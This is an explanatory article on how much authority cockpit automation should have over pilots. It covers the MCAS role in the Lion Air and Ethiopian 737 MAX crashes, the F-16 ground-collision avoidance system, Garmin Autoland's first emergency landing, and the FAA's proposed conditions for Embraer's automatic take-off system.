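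Flight 610 took off the next morning. At 06:20:35 local time, as the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall, and it continued for most of the flight. The flaps finished retracting at 06:22:33, and the stabiliser moved nose down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up, and the crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for about two minutes. The flaps then retracted again without either pilot mentioning them, and MCAS resumed at 06:25:27.

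KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes. The captain kept countering them with the trim switches and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. At one point, MCAS moved the trim 1.5 degrees in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to reverse it. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for and read the unreliable airspeed checklist and talked to a controller, who gave the flight eight heading changes.

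At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, but did not mention the constant need to trim. The trim indicator then read about 5 units (one unit is one degree, and zero is fully nose down). After a short trim input by the first officer, it read 5.4. The last minute went as follows.

| MCAS starts | Runs for | Trim falls to | First officer's pull on the column | First officer then trims up for |
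|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | not stated | 1 second |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb | 5 seconds in all |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb | 2 seconds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb | 2 seconds |

The pull on the control column peaked at 103 pounds. Certification rules allow a design to require at most 75 pounds from a pilot using both hands for a short time. MCAS activated again at 06:31:53, and the flight data recording ended one second later.

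### Ethiopian 302

In November 2018, before the second crash, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual to warn pilots about the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA instructed crews to switch off the trim motor and leave it off.

Shortly after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one, and the captain's stick shaker started, according to the summary of the preliminary Ethiopian report in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew tried to keep the autopilot engaged, which would have kept MCAS off, but failed.

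Once the flaps were up and the captain was flying by hand, MCAS trimmed nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain trimmed part of the way back. Five seconds after that input ended, MCAS trimmed nose down again. The captain fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them.

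This stopped MCAS but left the captain pulling back to keep the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder picked up two brief bursts of electric trim, a sign that the crew had restored power to the motor. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose down again, and the aircraft pitched into its final dive. The flight had lasted six minutes. SKYbrary adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that the crew found MCAS increasingly difficult, and finally impossible, to oppose.

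### Why the overrides failed

Pilots naturally pull back on the control column when the plane's nose drops. On other 737s, this also stops the motor from trimming nose down, so pilots can override the trim by reflex. MCAS needed to trim nose down while the pilot was pulling back, because pilots often reach a high angle of attack that way, so Boeing disabled the cutoff while MCAS was active. Pulling back still moved the elevators, which could counter one MCAS activation but not the combined effect of several.

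The electric trim switches could fully undo each MCAS input if the pilot held them long enough. A short press was worse than none because it reset MCAS, allowing it to activate again, without bringing the aircraft back into trim. KNKT observes that a crew could have stopped the repeated activations by leaving the switches alone, but a pilot who had never heard of MCAS would have had no reason to try that.

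Two cutout switches between the pilots stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim, which was the fastest way to reverse the nose-down trim already applied. The crew therefore had to retrim the aircraft before using the switches. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots used them while the aircraft was still out of trim.

The remaining option was a hand-turned wheel on either side of the centre console. The earlier Lion Air crew used it all the way to Jakarta. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots could not overcome the force of the air on the tail (Dekker and Woods, *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, 2024). That force grows roughly with the square of speed, so the wheel became harder to turn as the aircraft accelerated. The crew could get electric trim back only by reconnecting MCAS as well.

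### The assumption that pilots would respond in three seconds

Boeing's "major" classification depended on how it expected pilots to behave. It assumed that they would easily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would then trim away the extra force at once and follow any memorised procedure that applied. Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. The three-second response time it assumed also came from that guidance.

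The Lion Air captain pulled on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, but did not use electric trim until MCAS had run for its full ten seconds. On the second activation, the captain took eight seconds to trim. The Ethiopian captain first trimmed about 12 seconds after MCAS began. Pulling is the ordinary first response to a heavy control column, which is what these pilots felt. Recognising that something was repeatedly moving the stabiliser took far longer. The earlier Lion Air crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

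Boeing's simulator tests were unlikely to reveal this. The testers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a false vane reading, so the test pilots faced no stick shaker and no conflicting speeds or altitudes. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would respond to several alerts at once. In September 2019 it asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that such a failure could trigger, and to require the same of other airliner manufacturers. It also called for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a given design.

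The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, but KNKT reached much the same view in its final report a month later. KNKT also noted that the usual safety calculation includes the probability of equipment failure but leaves out human error, even where the pilot is the safeguard against that failure. MCAS depended on the pilot instead of a second sensor, and Boeing's analysis treated the pilot as completely reliable.

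### Should the crews have switched it off?

Some pilots put the main responsibility on the crews. John Zimmerman, writing in Air Facts Journal (2023), attributes both crashes to "pilots ceding too much authority to the automation" and argues that they forgot to turn the computer off. Code7700's *case study lion air 610* notes that the accident looks at first like a simple case of runaway trim, for which 737 pilots already had a procedure. The strongest evidence for this view is the flight to Jakarta the evening before, whose pilots also knew nothing about MCAS but still found the right switches. KNKT also criticises the accident crew's communication and reports that the first officer's difficulties handling the aircraft had appeared repeatedly in training.

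The captain countered MCAS for more than five minutes, so "ceding" is a poor description of what he did. The runaway procedure was written for a stabiliser that keeps moving, but MCAS moved it in bursts, stopped when the pilot trimmed and then paused. Pilots were also used to an older function that sometimes turned the trim wheel on its own. The stick shaker may have drowned out the noise of the wheel. Jalaeian and colleagues use the term "masking" for this problem, in which one signal hides another. Meanwhile, the first officer was working through an airspeed checklist that matched the messages on the displays.

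*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes who may stop a system from what evidence justifies stopping it. The Lion Air pilots had the switches and the authority to use them, but lacked the information they needed to know that they should. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots did switch MCAS off, and Zimmerman's argument does not explain why that failed to save them.

Better flying might have saved either aircraft. Reducing thrust would have made the Ethiopian crew's task easier, and a proper handover might have kept the Lion Air first officer from falling behind. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) describes the Indonesian report as treating Boeing as the catalyst in a chain of events that also required other factors. But only one of the three crews that faced a false MCAS activation on these flights landed, although Boeing had classified the failure as one that pilots could readily handle.

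### Wrong, strong and silent

Drawing on a warning from 1950, Dekker and Woods see the accidents as examples of the general danger of "literal-minded" machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the actual world. A false vane reading indicated an approaching stall, and MCAS responded in a way that would have been correct if the reading had been true.

Dekker and Woods call automation *strong* when it has a great deal of authority. Boeing gave MCAS the power to move the stabiliser repeatedly without the pilots' input. They call automation *silent* when people cannot easily see what it is doing or what it will do next. MCAS gave no message when it activated, and before the first crash the pilots' manuals did not describe it. Dekker and Woods add that such automation is often difficult to direct. This was also true of MCAS, which the crew could not disable without losing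 electric trim.

They also object to treating the software alone as "the automation", because this let people claim that the automation had not failed. They argue that the system includes the sensors, the alerts and the controls for stopping it, and that designers should treat this kind of misbehaviour as a main failure mode in every risk analysis. They expect the danger to grow as designers give autonomous systems more authority. Their paper argues from individual cases and does not measure how common the pattern is. Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 fit most of the pattern, though those crews knew that their aircraft had envelope protection.

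### The redesigned permission

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash. Boeing had already developed new MCAS software by the time KNKT published its report in October 2019 (Boeing, 2019). The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The new MCAS does the same job as the old one, but within tighter limits.

The first change is that the computers now compare both vanes and keep MCAS off if the readings disagree too much. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS in normal conditions. The comparison makes the plane more predictable, since a single faulty vane can no longer make the nose drop for no reason that the pilots can see. It would have kept MCAS off on both accident flights, where the vanes differed by about 21 and 59 degrees.

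MCAS can also activate only once for each episode of high angle of attack. If the pilot trims back, MCAS does not start again five seconds later and undo the correction. Engineers can test this deference to the pilot. The rule also closes the gap in the original limit, because small movements can no longer add up to a large one.

Under the third change, MCAS may never apply more trim than the pilot can counter with the control column alone. A pilot can therefore keep control by pulling back, without first identifying the fault, finding a checklist or reaching for a switch. In this respect MCAS is now closer to the soft limits on the 777.

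These terms do little to keep pilots informed. To address that, Boeing promised to make the vane-disagreement message work on every MAX before the aircraft returned to service, and it prepared new procedures and training. The vane comparison can also miss a fault, since two vanes can agree on a false reading, as they did on Lufthansa 1829. If that happened on a MAX, the pilots would have to rely on the limits on repetition and total trim, which do not depend on the vanes being right.

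## Automatic ground collision avoidance: taking control from the pilot for a few seconds

MCAS moved one surface on the tail, and Boeing's redesign removed most of its power to act against the pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16, a US Air Force fighter, has far more power. It takes over the flight controls, rolls the jet upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, without the pilot's approval. Auto-GCAS is conventional automation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) discusses it alongside runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a more complex controller (in Auto-GCAS's case, the pilot) and takes over near a safety limit.

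### How the recovery works

Auto-GCAS is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually without realising it. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed developed the system with the Air Force and NASA over nearly three decades, and it entered service in late 2014.

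The software predicts the jet's trajectory from its position and performance, and compares it with the ground profile from a stored terrain map. When the predicted trajectory touches the ground profile, the autopilot abruptly rolls the jet upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The pilot then gets control back.

An alert pilot can tell when an automatic recovery is about to start. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes two chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, that move toward each other as the jet nears the point where the system activates. According to DefenceTalk, the pilot can end a recovery at any time. The pilot can also switch the whole system off.

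### Pilots who cannot respond

An unconscious pilot cannot give the consent that Billings suggested automation might wait for. Fighter pilots may black out in hard turns as blood drains from the brain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery.

A jet can hit the ground well before that. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash in April 2018 describes a pilot of the Thunderbirds display team who flew upside down for about 22 seconds, pulled into a descending half-loop and blacked out after reaching more than 8 g. The pilot was unconscious for about five seconds, during which no warning could have helped, then began moving the controls again about one second before impact, and died. The board attributed the crash to the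 blackout, and its findings on the cause do not concern Auto-GCAS.

Auto-GCAS has recovered a jet in a similar emergency. A student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the F-16 dived towards the ground. The system rolled it level and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

A disoriented pilot is awake but has a false sense of which way the aircraft is pointing. In cloud or darkness, the inner ear gets used to a steady bank and stops registering it. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a June 2020 case involving an F-22, another fighter with a version of Auto-GCAS. While the pilot was flying in cloud and concentrating on a display, the jet rolled to 135 degrees of bank, halfway between wings vertical and upside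 down, and its nose kept falling. The system recovered the jet about 2,600 feet above the ground.

Earlier ground-collision systems mostly gave warnings. Lyons and colleagues list the drawbacks: false alarms reduce trust, an incapacitated pilot cannot respond, and a conscious one may misread the warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. The F-16 also has a recovery system that the pilot can activate, but it only helps pilots who realise they are disoriented.

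Letting pilots override the automatic recovery is harder to defend when they are disoriented than when they are alert. A pilot who wrongly feels level might mistake the abrupt roll for a malfunction and cancel it. The Air Force has said that disorientation was the most common cause of the dangerous attitudes in its recorded saves, so disoriented pilots clearly don't always cancel the recovery. But a list of saves excludes any pilot who cancelled a recovery and crashed.

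### Why avoiding collisions ranks last

Lyons and colleagues give the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, even though recovery is the system's purpose. This is partly because real recoveries are rare. Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves on a fleet of more than 600 equipped F-16s, so only about one jet in fifty has ever needed the system. If each equipped jet pulled up wrongly once a year, false recoveries would outnumber real ones by hundreds to one. Pilots would then switch the system off and lose its protection.

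The first requirement, "do no harm", favours doing nothing when the data are doubtful. A sudden 5 g pull can injure a pilot who is not braced for it, or put the jet in the path of another in formation. The FAA VAIL Project, which introduces ground collision avoidance for private flying, interprets "do no harm" to mean that the system must not make safety worse. The original MCAS would have failed that test, because it acted on one vane's reading even when the other vane's reading was different.

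This requirement also favours a single, simple manoeuvre. Engineers can test one roll and pull-up far more thoroughly than a choice of escape routes, and pilots know what to expect from it. But in some places, such as a narrow canyon with a steep end wall, turning might work where pulling straight up does not.

The system starts its recovery late because of the second requirement. An F-16 pilot may dive at a target to fire the gun, or fly low through valleys, and the system must not interrupt either. The same requirement means that the system should return control as soon as the jet is clear, and that the pilot should be able to stop a recovery. The third requirement applies only within those limits.

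Auto-GCAS returns control quickly, so a pilot who has blacked out for 12 seconds may still be unconscious when the recovery ends. The system gets the jet away from the ground but does not fly it back and land it. Some civil aircraft now have emergency landing systems that do this.

### What one second costs

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 560 mph), with its wings already level. In a pull-up at n times the force of gravity, gravity itself uses up roughly one g, and the rest bends the flight path upwards. The radius of the turn is therefore about

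r = v² / ((n − 1)g) = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,600 m.

The jet has to turn through 45 degrees to reach level flight, and on the way it loses

r × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 m.

This takes about five seconds. A recovery that begins 470 metres above flat ground just misses it.

Before the pull-up, the jet loses 250 × sin 45°, or about 177 metres of height every second. If the system starts one second early, the jet levels off 177 metres above the ground, and the pilot loses that much usable height. During a gun attack, the pilot may have meant to fire in that second. If the system starts one second late, the jet hits the ground. Engineers therefore want a margin for errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path, and for the time an upside-down jet needs to roll upright. But a larger margin makes the system more likely to interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up anyway.

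A harder pull reduces the conflict because the recovery can start later. At 3 g instead of 5 g, the same recovery would lose about 930 metres of altitude and have to start 2.6 seconds sooner, when many pilots would still consider the dive normal.

A real recovery fits the formula well. In March 2021, an F-22 pilot looking for another aircraft during a practice dogfight let the jet dive towards the Pacific. The system took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and the speed about 800 mph. The jet lost 2,790 feet, coming within 1,730 feet of the water. The formula gives about 2,750 feet for a 5 g pull, though the close agreement is partly luck, because the speed is rounded and the actual pull may have differed.

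### What counts as a nuisance

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a nuisance as an unnecessary, untimely and interruptive intervention. To quantify this, the Auto-GCAS team had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

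The team used these flights to work out the latest moment at which pilots would still consider an automatic recovery too early. The *nuisance budget*, as Lyons and colleagues call it, is the time between that moment and the last one at which a full-strength recovery would clear the ground. In the example above, a budget of 1.5 seconds would give the engineers about 265 metres of height to cover every error in the system.

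Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because the urgency of a given height depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. In the 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses 300 metres in 1.7 seconds, but at the same speed in a 10-degree dive it takes nearly seven. A recovery triggered at a fixed height would be too late in the steep dive or too early in the shallow one.

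The pilots judged recoveries by two criteria. A recovery has to be *aggressive*, using much of the jet's manoeuvring ability, and *timely*, starting neither so early that it is a nuisance nor so late that it fails. Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation could approximate the timing. They also argue that the timing criterion is the same for every aircraft, because the aggressive manoeuvre already reflects how well each type can turn.

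The F-22 has a cruder version, in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude and the software treats it as a floor regardless of the terrain below. The F-16 and F-35 versions adjust the recovery height to the terrain.

### Flight tests and saves

The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that by the autumn of 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 recoveries for the same project, which also tested recoveries started by the pilot. Engineers then adjusted the predictions, recoveries and height margins to prevent more crashes and reduce nuisance activations.

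With no failures in 1,670 attempts, the true failure rate in similar conditions is probably below about one in 550, at 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works once it starts, but weaker evidence about whether the system will start when it should on an ordinary flight, with a worn sensor or a map error.

According to the Air Force's latest dated count, reported by The Aviationist, the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s as of 2022. Lockheed Martin also counts 12 F-16s, with 13 pilots aboard. The F-22 has a single seat, so the total is 16 pilots in 15 aircraft.

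Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, and the Air Force and Lockheed disagree about two of the F-22 incidents. Lockheed accepts only the Alaskan case, following an analysis by a Defense Department safety office. The Air Force Safety Center also counts the dive towards the Pacific and a 2016 incident over the Gulf of Mexico. In the Gulf incident, the system only sounded an alert. The pilot had not noticed the descent, but pulled up unaided and levelled off at 1,430 feet. Popular Science explains that the F-22's fixed floor leaves more room for interpretation about what counts as a save, and that Lockheed lacked the data for its usual analysis.

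That dispute does not affect the F-16 cases, and there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would crash without intervention. But these tallies leave out nuisance activations, so they measure how well the system meets its third requirement but not its second.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service.

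### When the system loses its data or its power

An F-16 in South Korea suffered a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Within 30 seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it had lost both Auto-GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot where the horizon is. The jet later crashed. The fault disabled the automatic protection along with the pilot's instruments, when the pilot was most likely to need that protection.

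Bad navigation data could have a similar effect. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) covers a fatal F-16 crash in Michigan on a dark, cloudy night in December 2020. The jet had lost its GPS signal, and the pilot had been trying to realign the inertial navigation system in flight. The board blamed spatial disorientation, with the pilot's fixation and the GPS loss as contributing factors. It did not list an Auto-GCAS failure among the causes, and about a third of F-16s lacked the system a year or two later. Still, a system that depends on precise navigation would have been hard to rely on in that jet, and the missing data also made it harder for the pilot to stay oriented.

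### Pilots' distrust and what changed it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of US military slides, records "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to automatic ground collision avoidance, despite the lives it might save. Pilots can switch the system off, so their distrust could have made it useless.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had shaped their trust in the system. Avoiding false alarms mattered most. The pilots became much more accepting of the system once they were satisfied that it would not interfere with their flying. They had also watched it work repeatedly in tests. The chevrons helped them anticipate it, and the recovery was familiar because pilots train to make the same wings-level 5 g pull.

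The researchers interviewed a small group and did not test how much each factor contributed. One researcher came from the NASA centre that helped to develop the system. Test pilots also see many more recoveries than squadron pilots, most of whom will never experience a real one. The Air Force therefore planned a four-year field study of operational pilots to follow how their trust developed and record their concerns as well as the benefits, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Air Force Reserve Command says the squadron pilots in its account receive briefings on the system. One of them, O'Sullivan, said after seeing a recovery firsthand, "It does what it's supposed to and it works."

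The clearest sign that attitudes have changed is that other services are adopting the system. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that pilots and safety advocates had long pressed the US Navy for such a system, and that the Navy admits one could have prevented several fatal crashes. The Marine Corps led the work on a version for its older F/A-18s. One test squadron made 32 flights to check how it responded to dives, and another made 16 over desert and mountains to check for false activations. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin installing Auto-GCAS on its newer F/A-18s and its EA-18G electronic-warfare jets.

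Too much trust in the system is also dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them may fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had without it. The 98% figure depends on the same assumption, because it comes from crashes of pilots who flew without the system.

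## Automatic emergency landing and automatic take-off

Auto-GCAS flies a fighter for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot, whereas two newer civil systems fly a whole manoeuvre. Both are conventional automation, as far as their makers have described them. The avionics maker Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019 for emergencies in which the pilot may be unconscious. It can take a small aircraft to an airport, land it and stop it on the runway. Embraer designed its Enhanced Takeoff System (E2TS) for ordinary flights with two healthy pilots at the controls. E2TS raises an airliner's nose at take-off and flies the first part of the climb. The world's largest airline pilots' union opposes it.

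### How Autoland takes over and lands

Many aircraft with Autoland often fly with a single pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the passengers have nobody to fly the aircraft. Over 1,700 aircraft now have the system, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) lists three ways Garmin's Autoland can start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system also engages by itself if the pilot gives the aircraft no input for a certain time, or if the cabin loses pressure, because the air at cruising altitude is too thin to keep people conscious for long.

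After a loss of pressure, the system first brings the aircraft down to 15,000 feet and then starts the landing sequence unless a pilot steps in, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Like Auto-GCAS, it acts without waiting for consent. However, it may be unable to distinguish between a pilot who is unconscious, one who is busy and one who is content to let it fly.

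The system then selects an airport and navigates to it. The operator of the first aircraft to use Autoland in an emergency described the choice only as "a suitable airport per Garmin criteria". To choose well, the system has to weigh distance against runway length, weather and the terrain on the way, and an incapacitated pilot cannot correct a bad choice.

On the way, a synthetic voice broadcasts the aircraft's position and intentions on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency. It also broadcasts on the airport's tower frequency or, if there is no tower, on the frequency local pilots share. Near the airport, the system lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

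Pilots are allowed to use Autoland only in an emergency, but King Air Magazine reports that they can deactivate it whenever they choose. The operator called its function "binary (all-or-nothing)". A pilot who wants to change one thing, such as the choice of airport, apparently has to take over the whole landing.

### The King Air near Denver

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft was built in 1984, and a workshop in Missouri had added Autoland that February. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland steered the aircraft toward Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

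AIN pieced together what people on the ground and in nearby aircraft heard. The synthetic voice reported "pilot incapacitation" and announced a landing on runway 30 right in 19 minutes. The aircraft was then only two miles south of the airport, and it flew a wide circle to the southeast before lining up with the runway. The tower controller told another pilot to expect a King Air that had an emergency and no working radio. The controller also cleared the King Air to land on any runway, in case its crew could hear. The airport was closed to other traffic by the time the King Air was two miles from touchdown.

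The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. The two people aboard got out on their own, and fire officials reported that nobody received medical treatment, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. Garmin called this the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency".

### Could the crew have flown it themselves?

The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the reports that the pilots were incapacitated were incorrect and came solely from Autoland's own broadcasts. He said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on, watched how it performed and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

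Townsley said the crew left the system in control because the aircraft was in cloud, over mountains and picking up ice, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The all-or-nothing design was another reason, since cancelling would have given them every task at once. He cited the pilots' emergency authority under § 91.3, which makes the pilot in command the final authority. People usually invoke that rule to justify taking control from a machine, but the King Air pilots used it to leave the machine in control. That is just as much an exercise of authority, provided they could have done otherwise.

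Some independent evidence supports this. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just left the same airport, told AIN that somebody, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, reported a loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. The person made a couple of calls and then stopped. So at least one pilot was conscious and understood the problem at that point. The calls do not show how well either pilot could have flown an approach through icing cloud. The fact that both walked away does not show this either, since by then they had been in thicker air for some time.

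The official statements add little. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating. The NTSB said that it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. The explanation of what the crew decided, and why, therefore comes from the operator, which has an interest in describing its pilots' conduct as deliberate.

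Still, the decision as described was sensible. A crew with an unexplained pressure failure cannot be sure that the oxygen supply will last or that both masks are working. If this crew had cancelled Autoland and then passed out, they would have depended on the system to detect that and start again, perhaps with less height and fuel.

The decision was easier because the crew had already been heading to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*. Had the system picked a short runway in the mountains, the pilots would have had to weigh its flying against its choice of runway, because the all-or-nothing design would not have let them reject one and keep the other.

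The system had detected low cabin pressure and no intervention from the pilots, and it falsely broadcast that they were incapacitated, which it had no means of determining. In Denver this did little harm beyond closing the airport and confusing the fire department. But a controller who believes that both pilots are unconscious may stop offering them weather reports or another runway. A message that the pilots were "not responding" would have been closer to what the system had detected, and would have got the runway cleared just as fast.

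One landing is weak evidence for the claim, made by the company that installed the equipment, that this level of autonomy is "operational and proven". With one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be as low as 5% at 95% confidence. The wind was also light, at 6 knots and about 50 degrees off the runway, a crosswind of under 5 knots. The better evidence must come from certification testing, and King Air Magazine counts eight aircraft models with approval.

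### What Embraer's system does at take-off

Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, also offers Autoland. The trade outlet AviTrader reported in August 2026 that the company's Phenom 300EV business jet had been certified with it. Embraer designed its own automatic take-off system, E2TS, for the E195-E2, a twin-engined airliner with up to 146 seats. The company presented E2TS in July 2024 and has since renamed it the Embraer Auto Takeoff System, but the FAA's documents use the older name.

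On an ordinary take-off, the aircraft accelerates along the runway to a speed the crew has calculated beforehand. The pilot then pulls back to raise the nose, which pilots call *rotation*. Lift increases and the aircraft leaves the ground. Rotating late uses up runway, while rotating too early or too far adds drag and can scrape the tail.

E2TS engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off/go-around position. It automatically raises the nose at rotation speed and then controls pitch and bank during the initial climb. During the ground roll, the pilots keep the aircraft on the centreline while the system assists with the rudder. The system also takes over directional tracking once the aircraft is airborne, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*. The pilots check that the nose comes up when the aircraft reaches rotation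 speed.

Embraer's main argument for automatic take-off is consistency. Orient Aviation's *Embraer Auto Takeoff System first to receive regulatory approval* (2026) reports the company's claims that the system makes take-offs repeatable, reduces crew workload, increases range, improves safety, and allows more payload from short runways such as those at London City, Key West and Rio de Janeiro's Santos Dumont. A heavier aircraft needs more runway because it must reach a higher speed to take off. If every rotation happens at the right moment and rate, an airline can use the runway it saves to carry more passengers or fuel.

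AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification* reported in August 2026 that the crew would supervise the take-off and step in if necessary. The version of Embraer's announcement that Orient Aviation published does not mention an override. Pulling on the controls might disconnect the system, add to its command or meet resistance from it, and a pilot has to know which before the aircraft starts to roll.

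### The FAA's proposed conditions

When an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules did not foresee, the FAA can write *special conditions* for it. Embraer applied to add E2TS to the E195-E2's US approval in December 2021. The agency published its proposal on 27 October 2026 and took comments for 30 days. The existing rules assume that a person performs the rotation, so they allow for differences in how pilots do it. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, reports that the new conditions look instead at deviations that come from sensor accuracy and the system's tolerances. They contain three requirements:

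1. If an engine fails, the take-off distance must not exceed the published distance in the flight manual, even after allowing for the system's expected variations.
2. With both engines running, the system must not lengthen the applicable take-off distance by more than 1%.
3. The system must not produce unsafe flight characteristics, including when the aircraft is out of trim.

The second limit is so tight that few pilots could guarantee meeting it. Suppose a jet needs 1,500 metres to take off and is moving at 70 metres per second (about 136 knots) when its nose should rise. One per cent of the distance is 15 metres, which the jet covers in about a fifth of a second.

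The third deals with a common crew mistake, setting the tail for the wrong load. The usual elevator movement then raises the nose too quickly or too slowly. A pilot feels this and adjusts, and Embraer has to show that the software can also correct for it.

Brazil's regulator, ANAC, had already adopted a similar condition in September. *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* (Charpentreau, 2026) notes that ANAC's resolution leaves room to apply the same requirements to other aircraft. ANAC certified the system itself at the end of November. That does not authorise its use in the United States, where the FAA's conditions would only set the standard Embraer has to meet. Embraer has not said when an airline will start using the system.

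### The pilots' union's objection

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), whose Ron Rogers had criticised Airbus's hard limits in 1999, sent the FAA a letter of objection on 27 November. In it, Captain Christopher Sidor, who chairs the union's aircraft design and operations group, argued that a trained pilot's ability to perceive and respond to the unexpected is a primary safety barrier. He said E2TS weakens that barrier by "converting the pilot into a monitor of an automated maneuver" just when a fast, skilled reaction may be necessary (Ryan, 2026, *Pilots’ Union Opposes Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*).

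Pritchett's complaint about monitoring also applies to take-off, when pilots have almost no spare time. At 70 metres per second, a pilot who takes two seconds to notice that the nose has not risen, and to pull, uses 140 metres of runway, more than nine times the 15 metres that the FAA would allow the system in normal operation. A failure to rotate is easy to see because both pilots are watching for a particular speed, but a nose that rises slightly too fast would be harder to catch before the tail hits the runway.

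ALPA also asked how the system would respond to an engine failure or to *wind shear*, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. If wind shear reduces airspeed near the end of the runway, the pilot may have to raise the nose below the planned speed because there is no runway left to accelerate on. Software that waits for the planned speed would raise it too late, unless Embraer has provided for this or the pilot can act first. An engine failure swings the aircraft towards the failed engine, and around lift-off this would happen just as directional control was passing from the pilots to the system.

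The union therefore wants the FAA to require that pilots can override E2TS immediately and that they get visual and audible alerts if it malfunctions. This request suggests that the union did not find those requirements in the proposal. However, special conditions add to the rest of the code, so the aircraft could have an override even if the special conditions do not require one.

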